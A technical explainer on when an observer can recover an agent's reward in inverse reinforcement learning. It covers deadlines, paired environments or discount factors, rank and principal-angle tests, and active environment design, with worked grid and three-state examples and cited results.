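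Checking every sequence soon becomes impractical. On a five-by-five grid with four actions and a horizon of 15, there are 4¹⁴, or about 268 million, sequences to check. Cao and colleagues show that the check can be skipped if each state has as many linearly independent next-state distributions as possible next states. The results for deterministic moves, including the bounds on the horizon, then also apply, although this condition is stronger than necessary.

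Kim and colleagues left open when an observer can recover rewards in random or less connected environments. In *Learning True Objectives*, Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024) gave a polynomial-time test for any finite-horizon environment. They write the formula for the agent's choices as linear equations, one for each action in each state that the agent can occupy at each time. The unknowns are the rewards and the values. They then calculate which changes to the rewards still satisfy the equations, and the environment passes if the only such change is adding a constant. For the five-by-five grid, there are at most 1,500 equations and 475 unknowns.

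In their version of this grid, an action succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the agent moves to a random neighbouring cell or stays put. An inner cell has five possible next states but only four actions, so the shortcut of Cao and colleagues doesn't apply. The grid still passes from every starting cell at horizon 15. It would fail if the agent could never stay in the same cell, because each move would then take it to a cell of the opposite colour, with the cells coloured like a chessboard.

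Two grids with one-way passages also fail. In one, the agent starts at the bottom of a column where it can only move up. It passes through each cell at a fixed time whatever it does, so the observer cannot infer those cells' rewards. In the grid with the one-way door, the agent can choose how long to stay on the left before leaving. Neither environment is communicating, but they differ in how much control the agent has over the time it spends in a region.

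An observer can sometimes resolve the remaining ambiguity by assuming more about the reward. Shehab and colleagues also considered rewards that are weighted sums of an agent's distances to a burger restaurant and a vehicle charging station. With only two weights to recover, even the grid with the upward column passed for all four landmark placements they tried. In three of them, the observer could recover the exact reward, without an unknown constant.

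### Assumptions behind the deadline method

All these results require a reward function that doesn't change over time. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that if the reward function may change at every step, a soft-optimal agent's behaviour again leaves potential shaping undetermined, with a separate potential for each time step. A deadline then no longer lets us distinguish immediate reward from later reward.

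Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, propose choosing the reward that changes the fewest times. Their algorithm works backwards from the deadline, extending each period of constant reward as far as the behaviour allows before starting another. They prove that this minimises the number of changes. Choosing this reward is sensible when preferences are fairly stable, but the agent's actual reward may have changed more often.

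*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) analyses two groups of ten mice that moved freely through a labyrinth with 127 locations for seven hours. The model includes an action for staying in place, as Kim and colleagues recommend. But the water-deprived mice headed for the water port first, then gradually returned to the entrance once they had drunk enough. A researcher who assumed a constant reward for each location could mistake the effect of drinking for the effect of an approaching deadline. Including thirst in the state might restore a constant reward, but it would also make the environment to test larger.

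The observer must also know the terminal reward. Adding φ(s) to the terminal reward and φ(s) − γE[φ(s')] to the ordinary reward leaves behaviour unchanged, so if the terminal reward is unknown, all the ambiguity of the infinite-horizon problem returns. In the three-state world without discounting, an agent with rewards of 3, 0 and 1 and no terminal reward behaves exactly like one with rewards of 0, 3 and 1 that loses 3 if it finishes in A. An experimenter who removes a mouse from the maze should therefore consider whether the mouse cares where it is when it is removed.

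The agent has to know the deadline too. If an experimenter ends each run without warning, with the same probability at every step, this acts like a lower discount factor, as random restarts do. The observer then sees only a single unchanging policy again.

Finally, Cao and colleagues point out that the observer needs many separate runs, whereas one long run can be enough when the agent has no deadline. Each run shows at most one choice with exactly two decisions left, and only in the state the agent occupies at that point. The observer must also see the last decision in every state, including states where the agent rarely chooses to finish.

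## Observing the same agent in a second environment

A deadline is informative because it changes the agent's choices while its reward stays the same. An observer can get a similar effect without a deadline by watching the agent in a second environment, with different dynamics or a different discount factor. In the three-state world, for example, soft-optimal agents with rewards of 3, 0 and 1 for A, B and C, or of 0, 2.7 and 1, behave identically at γ = 0.9. The table gives the probability that each agent goes from A to B, with λ = 1, in this environment and in two altered versions of it:

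| Environment | Rewards 3, 0, 1 | Rewards 0, 2.7, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, γ = 0.9 | 64% | 64% |
| Original, γ = 0.5 | 53% | 62% |
| C leads to A instead of B, γ = 0.9 | 29% | 82% |

When C leads to A, both loops take two steps, so the log odds of going to B are γ(r(B) − r(C)). An observer can combine this with the percentage from the original environment to recover all three rewards up to a constant.

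Cao and colleagues proved that observing the agent in two sufficiently different environments is enough to recover the reward, even if the reward may also depend on the action. Whether the environments differ enough depends on their transition probabilities and discount factors, and two communicating environments can easily be too similar.

### Two expressions for one reward

As shown earlier, a soft-optimal agent's reward equals λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')], where the observer knows everything except V. If the agent has the same reward in environments 1 and 2, the observer has two expressions for it, one with V₁ and one with V₂. Setting them equal gives

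V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s')] − V₂(s) + γ₂E₂[V₂(s')] = λ log(π₂(a|s)/π₁(a|s))

for every state and action. The right-hand side is known, so these are linear equations in the two value functions. With n states and k actions in each, there are nk equations and 2n unknowns. Once the observer has found V₁, the formula for environment 1 gives the reward.

The equations can never determine the values completely, because adding c to every reward raises V₁ by c/(1 − γ₁) and V₂ by c/(1 − γ₂) without changing either policy. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if this is the only freedom left. Formally, whenever two functions w₁ and w₂ satisfy

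w₁(s) − γ₁E₁[w₁(s')] = w₂(s) − γ₂E₂[w₂(s')]

for every state and action, at least one of them must be constant, and the other is then constant too. Each side of this equation is a potential shaping term in its own environment. The condition therefore means that no change to the reward, other than adding a constant, counts as shaping in both environments.

In *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland and colleagues turned this condition into a computable test. The observer builds a matrix with one row for each state-action pair and two columns for each state. The first half of each row is a vector with 1 for the current state and 0 elsewhere, minus γ₁ times the next-state probabilities in environment 1, and the second half is the same for environment 2. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix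 has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. Like the test for state-only rewards, this one requires no observed behaviour.

The three-state world has only four possible moves, so its matrix has four rows and cannot reach the required rank of five. Adding a second version of this world with the same moves is not enough to determine the rewards, because each version supplies one percentage and the observer needs three to determine four rewards up to a constant. The comparison in the table worked only because the rewards there depended on the state alone.

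Larger environments often give more equations than the observer needs. With 18 states and five actions, there are 90 equations, at most 35 independent. The observer can use the other 55 to check whether any single reward fits both policies. If the agent's reward changed between the two environments, the equations will usually have no solution.

The reward must also depend only on the current state and action, not on the next state. Otherwise the expected reward for a given state and action changes with the dynamics, and the two expressions no longer describe the same reward. Changing only the discount factor avoids this problem.

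### Changing only the discount factor

Suppose that both environments have the same dynamics and differ only in their discount factors. If w₁ and w₂ describe a change that the observer cannot detect, rearranging the equation above gives

w₁(s) − w₂(s) = E[γ₁w₁(s') − γ₂w₂(s')] for every action.

The left-hand side does not depend on the action, so the function u = γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂ must have the same expected value at the next state whichever action the agent takes. If only constant functions have this property, u is constant and w₁ − w₂ equals the same constant. Solving these two equations for w₁ and w₂ shows that both are constant.

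The observer can therefore use a smaller matrix, made of the differences between the actions' transition probabilities in each state, which must have rank |S| − 1. Rolland and colleagues point out that this is the same test as for recovering a state-only reward from one environment. So if an observer can recover a state-only reward from behaviour at one discount factor, they can recover a state-action reward in the same environment from behaviour at two.

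In the three-state world, the agent has a choice only in A, between B and C. With the columns in the order A, B, C, the matrix is the single row (0, 1, −1). Its rank is 1, so the world fails the test, which requires a rank of 2. If the agent can also stay in B, the choice there between A and B adds the row (1, −1, 0). The rank is then 2, and two discount factors are enough to recover all five rewards up to a constant.

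Without the option to stay, we can calculate what two discount factors leave hidden. For γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.5, the observer cannot detect the following change:

| Move | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| A to B | +1.45 |
| A to C | +1 |
| B to A | −1.4 |
| C to B | +0.45 |

At both discount factors, an agent gains exactly 1 from this change whether it repeats the short loop or the long loop forever. At γ = 0.7, the gains are 0.92 for the short loop and 0.96 for the long one, so the agent's behaviour changes. A third discount factor would therefore complete the recovery.

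The test is the same as for state-only rewards, so the earlier results for grids still apply. The communicating grid whose opposite edges join fails the test, and the grid with a one-way door passes it.

An experimenter cannot easily make an agent less patient, but restarting the environment at random has the same effect if the agent knows about the restarts. With γ = 0.9, a restart probability of 0.1 at each step lowers the effective discount factor to 0.81.

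### When the discount factors are unknown

Observers more often find agents who already differ in patience. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, give the example of intensive care units, which differ in how quickly they take patients off ventilators. They interpret a more aggressive approach as a lower discount factor. But the observer isn't told the discount factors.

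If the observer assumes the wrong discount factors, the equations may have no solution, which at least reveals the mistake. But they may instead have a single solution that is not the agents' reward. Yao and colleagues found this in a small test problem in which soft-optimal agents weigh the size of a reward against the chance of getting it. With two agents, they tried every pair of discount factors in steps of 0.01, and each pair gave a unique reward (up to a constant) that reproduced both policies. About 40% of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks. With three agents, only the true discount factors fitted, both in this problem and in two others.

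A third agent helps if it adds more percentages than unknowns. All three agents share one reward, so each additional agent adds only its own discount factor to the unknowns. In the three-state world, each agent also adds only one percentage, so adding agents isn't enough to determine the reward. With any number of agents, the observer could still offset a small error in the reward by adjusting every agent's discount factor.

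### Variables that the agent cannot influence

Some environments fail the rank test whatever the observer pairs them with. Rolland and colleagues call a variable exogenous if its next value depends only on its current value, and not on the agent's actions or anything else in the state. Examples are the weather and, for a small investor, stock prices. An exogenous variable may still affect everything else, as when rain makes a road slippery. If all the observed environments contain the same exogenous variable, the observer cannot recover the reward up to a constant, however many environments there are.

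Suppose the agent receives an extra 1 on every rainy day. Let φ be the expected discounted total of these bonuses from today onwards, which depends only on today's weather. Then φ today minus γ times the expected φ tomorrow equals today's bonus, so the bonus is potential shaping. In a drier climate φ would be different, but the bonus would still be shaping. The agent therefore behaves the same with or without the bonus in any climate, so the observer cannot tell whether it likes rain. The same is true of every other kind of weather, so at least one unknown constant remains for each.

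The observer can still learn how the weather affects the agent's preferences among the things it controls, such as whether it prefers to be indoors when it rains. If the agent can never influence the weather, the missing constants don't matter for predicting its behaviour. They would matter if the agent could move to a drier city, and watching it make that choice would be one way to learn about them.

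A communicating environment can contain an exogenous variable because the definition requires only that the agent can get to every state from every other, not that it can affect how often it gets there. For example, the four-by-four grid with outer walls and no door could have weather that randomly changes or stays the same at each step. The agent can get from any cell in any weather to any other combination of cell and weather, so all 32 states communicate, but it can't control how often it rains.

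Every periodic communicating environment also has a hidden exogenous variable. In the ring of four rooms, whether the agent's room is odd or even depends only on the previous room. This is why a deadline could not separate the rewards of the two groups. A second discount factor or set of passages would not either, unless some passage broke the alternation.

### Using known features of the reward

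An observer who knows which features the agent cares about can restrict the possible rewards. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, such as distance travelled and fuel used, with unknown weights. Both expressions for the reward must then equal this sum, which gives 2nk equations in 2n + d unknowns. Rolland and colleagues proved that the observer can recover the reward up to a constant if the matrix of this system has rank 2n + d − 1. If no weighted sum of the features is constant, the rank can reach 2n + d, in which case the observer recovers the exact reward.

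A state-only reward is a special case with one feature for each state. In the three-state world with two positive discount factors, this gives eight equations in nine unknowns, and the rank is eight, as required. This restriction rules out the hidden change described earlier, because that change gives different rewards to the two moves from A.

Rolland and colleagues applied the method to a standard economic model of investment. A firm chooses how much to invest, which determines its future capital, while its productivity fluctuates regardless of what it does. With 20 levels each of capital and productivity, the model has 400 states, so the rank test requires a rank of 799. For two environments that differed in how much productivity fluctuated, the rank was 552. That leaves 248 free dimensions, and the 20 levels of productivity account for only 20 of them, so the exogenous productivity variable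 was not the only obstacle to recovering the reward.

They then assumed that the firm's reward depended only on its output, its existing capital after depreciation and its investment. The rank rose to 803, or 2 × 400 + 3, so these two environments were enough to recover the exact reward. The improvement comes entirely from the assumption. If the firm's managers also cared about something else, such as the size of their workforce, the method would fit their behaviour using the wrong three features.

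### Simulated tests and noisy data

Cao and colleagues tested the basic idea in a random environment with ten states and five actions. The rewards they found from one policy, at γ = 0.95, reproduced the agent's choice probabilities to within about one part in ten thousand but differed substantially from the true reward. When they added the agent's policy at γ = 0.25, six runs from different starting points all recovered the reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

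Rolland and colleagues ran the rank test on random transitions with 18 states and five actions. In all 100 trials the rank was 35, the required 2 × 18 − 1. We would expect this, since matrices of random numbers nearly always have the highest rank the constraints allow. When the test fails, the cause is regularities in real environments, such as walls, alternating moves and weather.

Their 100-cell grid is more informative. The agent could move in four directions. It received a reward for each cell and a penalty of 30 for moving right, 20 for moving down and 10 for moving left. With some probability, it moved to a random neighbouring cell regardless of its choice. A pair of environments with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4 and a discount factor of 0.9 passed the test, as did a pair with the same probability but different discount factors. Observing the agent in either pair was enough to recover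 the reward, including the penalties, up to a constant.

These experiments used exact policies and dynamics. When these are estimated, the rank test can mislead, because small random errors nearly always raise the rank of a matrix that should fail the test. For example, if an observer estimates the weather separately for each action, the agent will appear to influence it slightly, and the environment may appear to pass.

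The remedy is to check how far the matrix is from failing. Its singular values measure how strongly it responds to changes in different directions. The smallest is always zero, because of the freedom to add a constant, and the test fails if the second smallest is zero too. Rolland and colleagues proved that the true environments pass if the second smallest singular value of the estimated matrix exceeds

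ε √(2|A|) max(γ₁, γ₂),

where |A| is the number of actions and ε is the largest error in any estimated transition matrix, measured by the spectral norm. With four actions and discount factors of 0.9, the threshold is about 2.5ε. Halving ε takes roughly four times as much data.

Even if the environments truly pass, a small singular value makes the observer's conclusions very sensitive to errors in the policy. At γ = 0.9, the two agents from the start of this section both go from A to B 64% of the time. If the second discount factor is 0.5, their percentages differ by nine points, and about 120 observed choices are enough to make this difference twice the standard error. If it is 0.89, the rank is the same, but the percentages are 63.6% and 63.9%, and the observer needs about 115,000 choices.

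### Predicting behaviour in a third environment

An observer who only wants to predict what the agent will do in a third environment may not need to recover the reward up to a constant. The prediction will be right if every change to the reward that leaves the agent's policy the same in the first two environments also leaves it the same in the third. Rolland and colleagues give an exact test for this condition, in which the observer adds the third environment to the matrix, introducing |S| new unknowns for its value function, and checks whether the rank rises by exactly |S|. If it does, every reward that fits the first two policies gives the right policy in the third environment. If it rises by more, some of those rewards give the wrong policy. The observer needs to know the third environment's dynamics and discount factor but does not need to see the agent act there.

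The investment model passes this test. Observing the firm in two environments was not enough to determine its reward, but it was enough to predict its behaviour in a third where productivity fluctuated much more. In a windy grid with 400 states, where the agent's moves combine with an exogenous wind, observing the agent under four wind distributions was enough to predict its behaviour under any other, and observing more did not help. Rolland and colleagues conjecture that the number needed depends on how many directions the wind can take.

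When only the discount factor changes, observing the agent at two discount factors is enough to predict its behaviour at every other one if there is some action whose order never matters. This means that taking the action before or after any other leads to the same distribution of states, which is easy to check. The grid whose opposite edges join satisfies this condition, since going up and then right leads to the same cell as going right and then up. The observer cannot recover the reward there, but any reward that fits the behaviour at two discount factors also fits it at the rest. The three-state world does not satisfy the condition, and as the hidden change showed, a reward that fits at 0.9 and 0.5 may fail at 0.7.

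All these tests assume that the observer knows the policies exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example of what can go wrong when the observer does not. The example has two states, 0 and 1, with two actions in each. The agent receives a reward of 1 in state 1. In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. In the second, this probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it by β. Both environments are communicating, and the pair passes the rank test for any β above zero.

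With β = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the agent in the second environment takes that action about 49.8% of the time. If its reward in state 1 were −1 instead, it would take the action about 50.2% of the time. An observer with limited data could easily conclude that the agent dislikes the state it prefers. In a third environment, where the agent in state 1 can choose whether to leave, it leaves 34% of the time under its true reward, but an observer who inferred the mistaken reward would predict 64%.

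To measure this danger, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour treat the reward changes hidden in each environment as a subspace of the space of all rewards. They compare two such subspaces by their principal angles, which generalise the angle between two lines or planes. The smallest angle is always zero because both subspaces contain the constant rewards. The second smallest is above zero exactly when the pair of environments passes the rank test, and a larger angle means the pair passes by a wider margin.

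If a reward makes both observed agents' behaviour optimal to within a small error, then the loss from using it in any new environment is provably at most that error times a constant, divided by sin²(θ/2), where θ is the second angle. When the angle is small, halving it roughly quadruples the bound. In a windy-grid experiment, one agent faced a north wind and the other an east wind, and between a thousand and a million demonstrations were used to recover rewards. Stronger winds made the angle larger, and the recovered rewards then transferred better to a south wind and to a windless grid with rearranged controls.

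The bound is too loose to use as a forecast. For entropy bonuses, it includes a factor equal to the number of actions raised to the power 2 + 1/(1 − γ). With four actions and γ = 0.9, this factor alone is about 17 million. The angle is more useful for comparing pairs of environments, and *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses principal angles to construct sets of test environments.

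A reward learned in only one environment can also transfer if the new environment is similar enough. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this similarity by the largest principal angle, which is small when the transition probabilities are close. Their guarantee is compatible with Skalse and Abate's finding that no change in the dynamics is small enough to be safe, because Skalse and Abate's counterexamples use arbitrarily large rewards that depend on the next state, whereas the guarantee covers state-action rewards of limited size.

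Both angle-based guarantees require every policy to visit every state with at least some minimum discounted frequency. A communicating environment does not ensure this. If the agent in the three-state world always starts in A, a policy that keeps to the short loop never visits C. Starting some runs in every state meets the requirement, even in an environment with one-way doors. Rolland and colleagues start from the complete policies, so they do not need to assume a minimum frequency or ergodic environments.

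Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also work with finite data, but from a single source environment. They remove the ambiguity by assumption, fixing the average reward in each state under a chosen anchor policy. They then solve the equations for both environments together, instead of following the usual approach of estimating the reward in the source environment and then finding the best policy for it in the target. Solving them together largely prevents small errors in the source values from carrying over to the target. They confirmed the advantage in a simulator of sepsis treatment.

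With unlimited data the two methods give the same answer, so solving the equations together cannot correct a wrong anchor. Hao and colleagues' error bounds assume coverage but not ergodicity. For the joint method, coverage means that the source data must include the states and actions that the best policy in the target environment would use. If doctors in the source hospital never gave a certain drug to a certain kind of patient, their records cannot support a policy that gives it to those patients.

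## Choosing which environments to show the agent

An observer can use rank tests and principal angles to check whether a given set of environments is informative enough. An experimenter who can build environments can also give the agent exactly the choices that would settle what is still unknown. A psychologist can move the walls of a maze, and a robotics laboratory can change the weight of the objects a robot handles. If the experimenter can set the transitions freely, 13 environments, none of them communicating, are enough to recover a state-only reward over 100 states to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

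### Setting any transitions

Amin and Singh study a strictly optimal agent whose reward depends only on the state. The experimenter can choose any transition probabilities between a fixed set of d states and sees the agent's whole policy in each environment. The aim is to recover the reward, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

The experimenter first finds the best and worst states. They divide the states into pairs and, in each state, give the agent one action that keeps it there and one that moves it to the other state of the pair. If the agent stays in s, then r(s) is at least the reward of the other state, and if it moves, r(s) is at most that reward. One environment holds d/2 pairs, so it halves the number of candidates for the best state. The experimenter then pairs the remaining candidates in a new environment, and repeats this until only one is left. These later environments can also pair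 the states eliminated in the first round, to find the worst state.

The experimenter then makes the best and worst states absorbing. In every other state, the agent can either stay forever or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability p and to the worst state otherwise. Staying gives a reward of r(s) on every later step, while the gamble gives 1 on every later step with probability p and 0 otherwise. The agent therefore gambles if p is above r(s) and stays if p is below it. The experimenter can find r(s) by binary search over p. Because each state can have its own p, each environment halves the range of possible rewards for all of these states at once.

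Suppose that states 1 to 4 have rewards of 3, 10, 0 and 6, which rescale to 0.3, 1, 0 and 0.6.

| Environment | Choices | What the agent does | What the experimenter learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pairs 1–2 and 3–4 | Prefers 2 and 4 | The best is 2 or 4, the worst is 1 or 3 |
| 2 | Pairs 2–4 and 1–3 | Prefers 2 and 1 | The best is 2, the worst is 3 |
| 3 | Gambles at p = 0.5 in 1 and 4 | Gambles in 1, stays in 4 | r(1) ≤ 0.5, r(4) ≥ 0.5 |
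| 4 | p = 0.25 in 1, p = 0.75 in 4 | Stays in 1, gambles in 4 | r(1) is 0.25 to 0.5, r(4) is 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 5 | p = 0.375 in 1, p = 0.625 in 4 | Gambles in both | r(1) is 0.25 to 0.375, r(4) is 0.5 to 0.625 |
| 6 | p = 0.3125 in 1, p = 0.5625 in 4 | Gambles in 1, stays in 4 | r(1) is 0.25 to 0.3125, r(4) is 0.5625 to 0.625 |

The midpoints of the final ranges, 0.28 and 0.59, are within about 0.03 of the true values. In general, the number of environments needed for an error of at most ε grows no faster than the logarithm of d/ε, written O(log(d/ε)). For 100 states and an error of 0.01, the experimenter needs seven environments to find the best and worst states and six more for the gambles.

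The experimenter does not need to know the discount factor. In both phases the agent compares two constant streams of reward, or gambles between them, and it ranks these the same way under any discount factor above zero.

The method assumes that the reward depends only on the state. An agent that dislikes moving may stay in the worse of two states. The experimenter can detect a preference for one action by swapping the effects of the two actions, but the swap does not reveal a dislike of movement itself.

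### How much one run reveals

During the pairing phase, the environment consists of separate islands with two states each. During the gambling phase, it contains two states that the agent can never leave. This separation makes the agent's choices easy to interpret, because a choice on one island cannot depend on rewards elsewhere. In a connected maze, an agent that turns left may be responding to many rewards further along.

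The drawback is that the method needs policy observation. If the experimenter places the agent in one state and watches a single run, the agent never leaves its island, so the experimenter sees only one of the d/2 comparisons. In the gambling phase, the experimenter learns only whether the agent gambles in its starting state.

For 100 states, the experimenter needs 148 comparisons to find the best and worst states, then six gambles for each of the other 98, for a total of 736 choices. An experimenter who can start the agent in any state can collect these choices in 736 very short runs across 13 environments. With only one run per environment, the experimenter needs 736 environments.

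The experimenter can remove this problem without affecting the agent's choices by restarting the agent in a random state, at each step with a fixed probability. Restarts act like a lower discount factor, and the choices in Amin and Singh's environments are the same at any positive discount factor. Restarts also make the environment communicating, so one long run eventually shows every choice. With 50 islands and a restart probability of 0.1, the agent needs about 2,250 steps on average to visit them all.

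### Changing the task instead of the transitions

Giving someone a new task is often easier than rebuilding their surroundings. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a person maximises the sum of an unknown personal reward and a known task reward. For example, a driver whose task is to parallel park might also care about not boxing in the neighbouring cars, which the task reward leaves out.

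Kareem Amin, Nan Jiang and Satinder Singh show that an experimenter who sets the task reward needs only one environment to recover a person's own rewards. It has an absorbing reference state, whose personal reward they fix at 0. In every other state s, with personal reward r(s), the person can stay or move to the reference state. If the task pays t in state s and nothing in the reference state, the person stays when r(s) + t is positive and leaves when it is negative. By varying t in each state, the experimenter can run a binary search for r(s) in every state at once. If the personal rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven tasks are enough for an error below 0.01.

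This number does not depend on the number of states. The task reward provides a known unit of measurement, so the experimenter does not need to find the best and worst states first. But the runs must still start in every state, and each task needs more runs as the number of states grows.

New task rewards cannot make up for an environment that gives the agent too little control. If a change to the personal reward adds the same amount to every policy's return, no task reward will reveal it. In the three-state world, an agent that starts in A has only two deterministic policies, one for each loop. Whatever tasks the experimenter sets, the agent's choices depend on a single combination of the three rewards, so the experimenter can't determine two reward differences from them.

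Amin, Jiang and Singh also consider a learner that must act on the person's behalf in tasks it did not choose. The learner proposes a policy for each task. If the policy's return falls short of the best possible by more than ε, the person corrects the learner by demonstrating an optimal policy. The learner keeps an ellipsoid that contains every reward still possible, and acts as if the reward at its centre were correct. A correction rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the learner then draws the smallest ellipsoid around the other half. With d unknown rewards, this multiplies the volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))), which leads to a limit of

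2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε)

corrections in total. For ten unknown rewards and ε = 0.01, the limit is about 1,570. This may be pessimistic, but in the worst case every algorithm needs a number of corrections that grows at least in proportion to d log(1/ε).

The learner may stop making mistakes without having recovered the reward. If the same task comes up every day, it can copy the first demonstration and never need another correction. A long record without mistakes therefore doesn't show that the learner knows the reward unless the tasks were varied enough to expose its errors.

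When the person demonstrates single trajectories instead of complete policies, Amin, Jiang and Singh have them take over in the state where the learner went wrong, because a demonstration from the usual start might never reach that state. The learner must also average over many demonstrations, which raises the limit on the number of mistakes by a factor of roughly 1/ε².

### Choosing from a limited set

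Most experimenters cannot make an agent jump between arbitrary states, but they may be able to choose from a set of possible mazes. For this case, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule that uses the volume of the region of rewards that fit the behaviour so far. For each maze, the experimenter works out the smallest reduction in volume that any possible behaviour would produce, and then chooses the maze for which this minimum is largest.

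The rule works well because observations have diminishing returns. Seeing a particular behaviour in a particular maze never rules out more volume later than it would have earlier. Amin and Singh prove that if the best possible strategy can guarantee a certain reduction in volume with n mazes, the greedy rule achieves that reduction, to within 1% of the original volume, with about 4.6n mazes.

They tested the rule on ten-by-ten mazes. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The agent's discount factor was 0.8, and the experimenter saw its full policy in each maze. Computing the exact reductions in volume would have been impractical, so the experimenter estimated them from 1,000 sampled rewards and considered ten random mazes per round.

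| Method | Largest error in any cell's reward |
|---|---|
| Best result from a single maze | above 5 |
| Best random selection, 25 mazes | 0.97 |
| Greedy rule, 16 mazes | 0.97 |
| Greedy rule, 25 mazes | 0.27 |

An error of 0.97 is almost as large as the difference between a reward of 1 and no reward, while an error of 0.27 is about a quarter of that difference. Random selection also seemed to stop improving, perhaps because typical random mazes provided no new information.

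Volume weights uncertainty about the reward in every state equally, even in states that no sensible policy would visit. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead choose the environment in which the remaining uncertainty would reduce the return most. They start from a probability distribution over possible reward functions. The Bayesian regret of a policy is how much less return it is expected to earn than the best policy for each reward function, averaged over this distribution. For each environment they find the policy with the lowest Bayesian regret, then select the environment where this lowest regret is highest.

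Suppose a strictly optimal agent in the three-state world is equally likely to have either of two reward functions. The first gives A, B and C rewards of 3, 0 and 1, and the second gives them 0, 2.7 and 1. At γ = 0.9, the agent goes from A to B under both functions, so the same policy is optimal for both and the regret is zero. Watching the agent there would not show which function it has. If the environment is changed so that C leads to A, the best action in A is C under the first function and B under the second. For an agent that starts in A, always choosing B loses 4.74 if the first function is correct, and always choosing C loses 8.05 if the second is. The lowest Bayesian regret is therefore half of 4.74, or 2.37, and the rule selects the changed environment.

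If the highest regret falls to zero, the average of the remaining rewards gives an optimal policy in every available environment. The experimenter can then stop, even if several rewards still fit.

Kleine Buening and colleagues first tested the rule in a maze with three goals and several strips of lava for the agent to avoid. Their method chose where to place obstacles and observed two runs in each layout. After three layouts, it had located all three goals and most of the lava. When the layout stayed the same, the agent visited only the nearest goal, and three random layouts also left some goals undiscovered.

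The evidence from their simulated control tasks is weaker. Each method learned a reward from 50 runs and used it to train new policies in ten unseen test environments. The table gives average returns on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

| Task | One environment | Random selection | Regret rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 52 | 53 | 71 |
| Swimmer | 44 | 53 | 69 |
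| Hopper | 34 | 56 | 52 |
| HalfCheetah | 16 | 40 | 35 |

The regret rule clearly beat random selection in the maze, but its advantage in Swimmer was less certain. Random selection scored slightly higher in Hopper and HalfCheetah, though the differences were within the margin of error. In Swimmer, copying the expert's behaviour from one environment scored 130, so inferring a reward was unnecessary there.

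### Measuring the information in an environment

Neither rule guarantees how many demonstrations an experimenter will need when each is a single, partly random run. Villin and colleagues provide such a guarantee in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent is soft-optimal, makes a fixed number of decisions per run and has a reward that depends on known features with unknown weights. In each round, the experimenter chooses one environment from a finite set.

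They measure the information in an environment by how strongly the agent's behaviour there would respond to small changes in the reward. In a single choice between two actions, the information about one action's reward is

p(1 − p)/λ,

where p is the probability that the agent takes that action. With λ = 1, this is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.20 when it is 73% and only 0.01 when it is 99%. Choices are most informative when the agent is nearly indifferent, which is also where Amin and Singh's binary search ends up.

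In a larger environment, the information is a matrix that covers every direction in which the reward could change, such as raising A's reward while lowering B's. The information is zero in directions that amount to potential shaping and for rewards in states the agent cannot reach.

Information from successive rounds adds up. To select the next environment, the experimenter divides the information each one would add in each direction by the information they already have in that direction, and picks the environment with the largest ratio. Suppose they have 10 units of information in one direction and 0.5 in another. An environment that would add 2 units in the first direction and 0.1 in the second has a ratio of 0.2 in both. An environment that would add nothing in the first and 0.4 units in the second has a ratio of 0.8 in the second, so the experimenter selects it, although it adds less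 information in total. They then have 0.9 units in the second direction, so that environment's ratio falls to 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44.

This ratio also limits the loss from using the current reward estimate to choose a policy in an environment. The loss is at most the environment's ratio multiplied by a number that is the same for all environments. The environment with the largest ratio therefore has the weakest guarantee, and it is also the best place to collect more data.

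The amount of information depends on the agent's reward, which the experimenter doesn't know at the start. Villin and colleagues therefore begin with a warm-up phase, in which the experimenter uses each environment in turn until the reward estimate is reliable. In the active phase, the experimenter calculates the ratios from the current estimate and updates the estimate after each round.

After n rounds with m runs in each, the loss in the worst available environment is at most of the order of

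d* × d_U/(nm),

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here d_U is the number of independent directions that the environments reveal between them. The other factor, d*, equals λd_U when transitions are deterministic and can be larger when they are random. The bound holds if the warm-up takes up no more than half of the rounds and m is not extremely large.

This bound does not contain the number of environments, although a larger set needs a longer warm-up. If the experimenter instead kept cycling through all the environments, the bound would contain their number in place of d_U. Adding 1,000 redundant mazes would weaken the bound for cycling but not the one for active selection.

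The environments do not have to be communicating, and the agent does not have to visit every state. If an environment never reveals some aspect of the reward, that aspect cannot affect behaviour in that environment, so an error in it does no harm there.

It can do harm in an environment outside the set, where the bound has an extra term for directions that matter there but that no available environment reveals. More demonstrations do not reduce this term, just as they could not reveal whether the agent in the earlier weather example liked rain. The only way to reduce it is to add an environment in which the agent can make a relevant choice.

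A wrong λ also leaves an error that more data cannot remove. For small mistakes in λ, the resulting loss grows with the square of the relative error, so a 10% error causes about a quarter of the loss that a 20% error does.

### Results in random environments and mazes

Villin and colleagues tested their method on sets of ten environments, each with 20 states and five actions. In one kind of set, the environments were meant to differ from one another by similar amounts. In the other, some were much more unusual than the rest. After 100 runs, they measured the largest loss in 1,000 new environments. The table gives averages over 20 repetitions, multiplied by 100.

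| Method | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then active selection | 2.93 | 13.63 |
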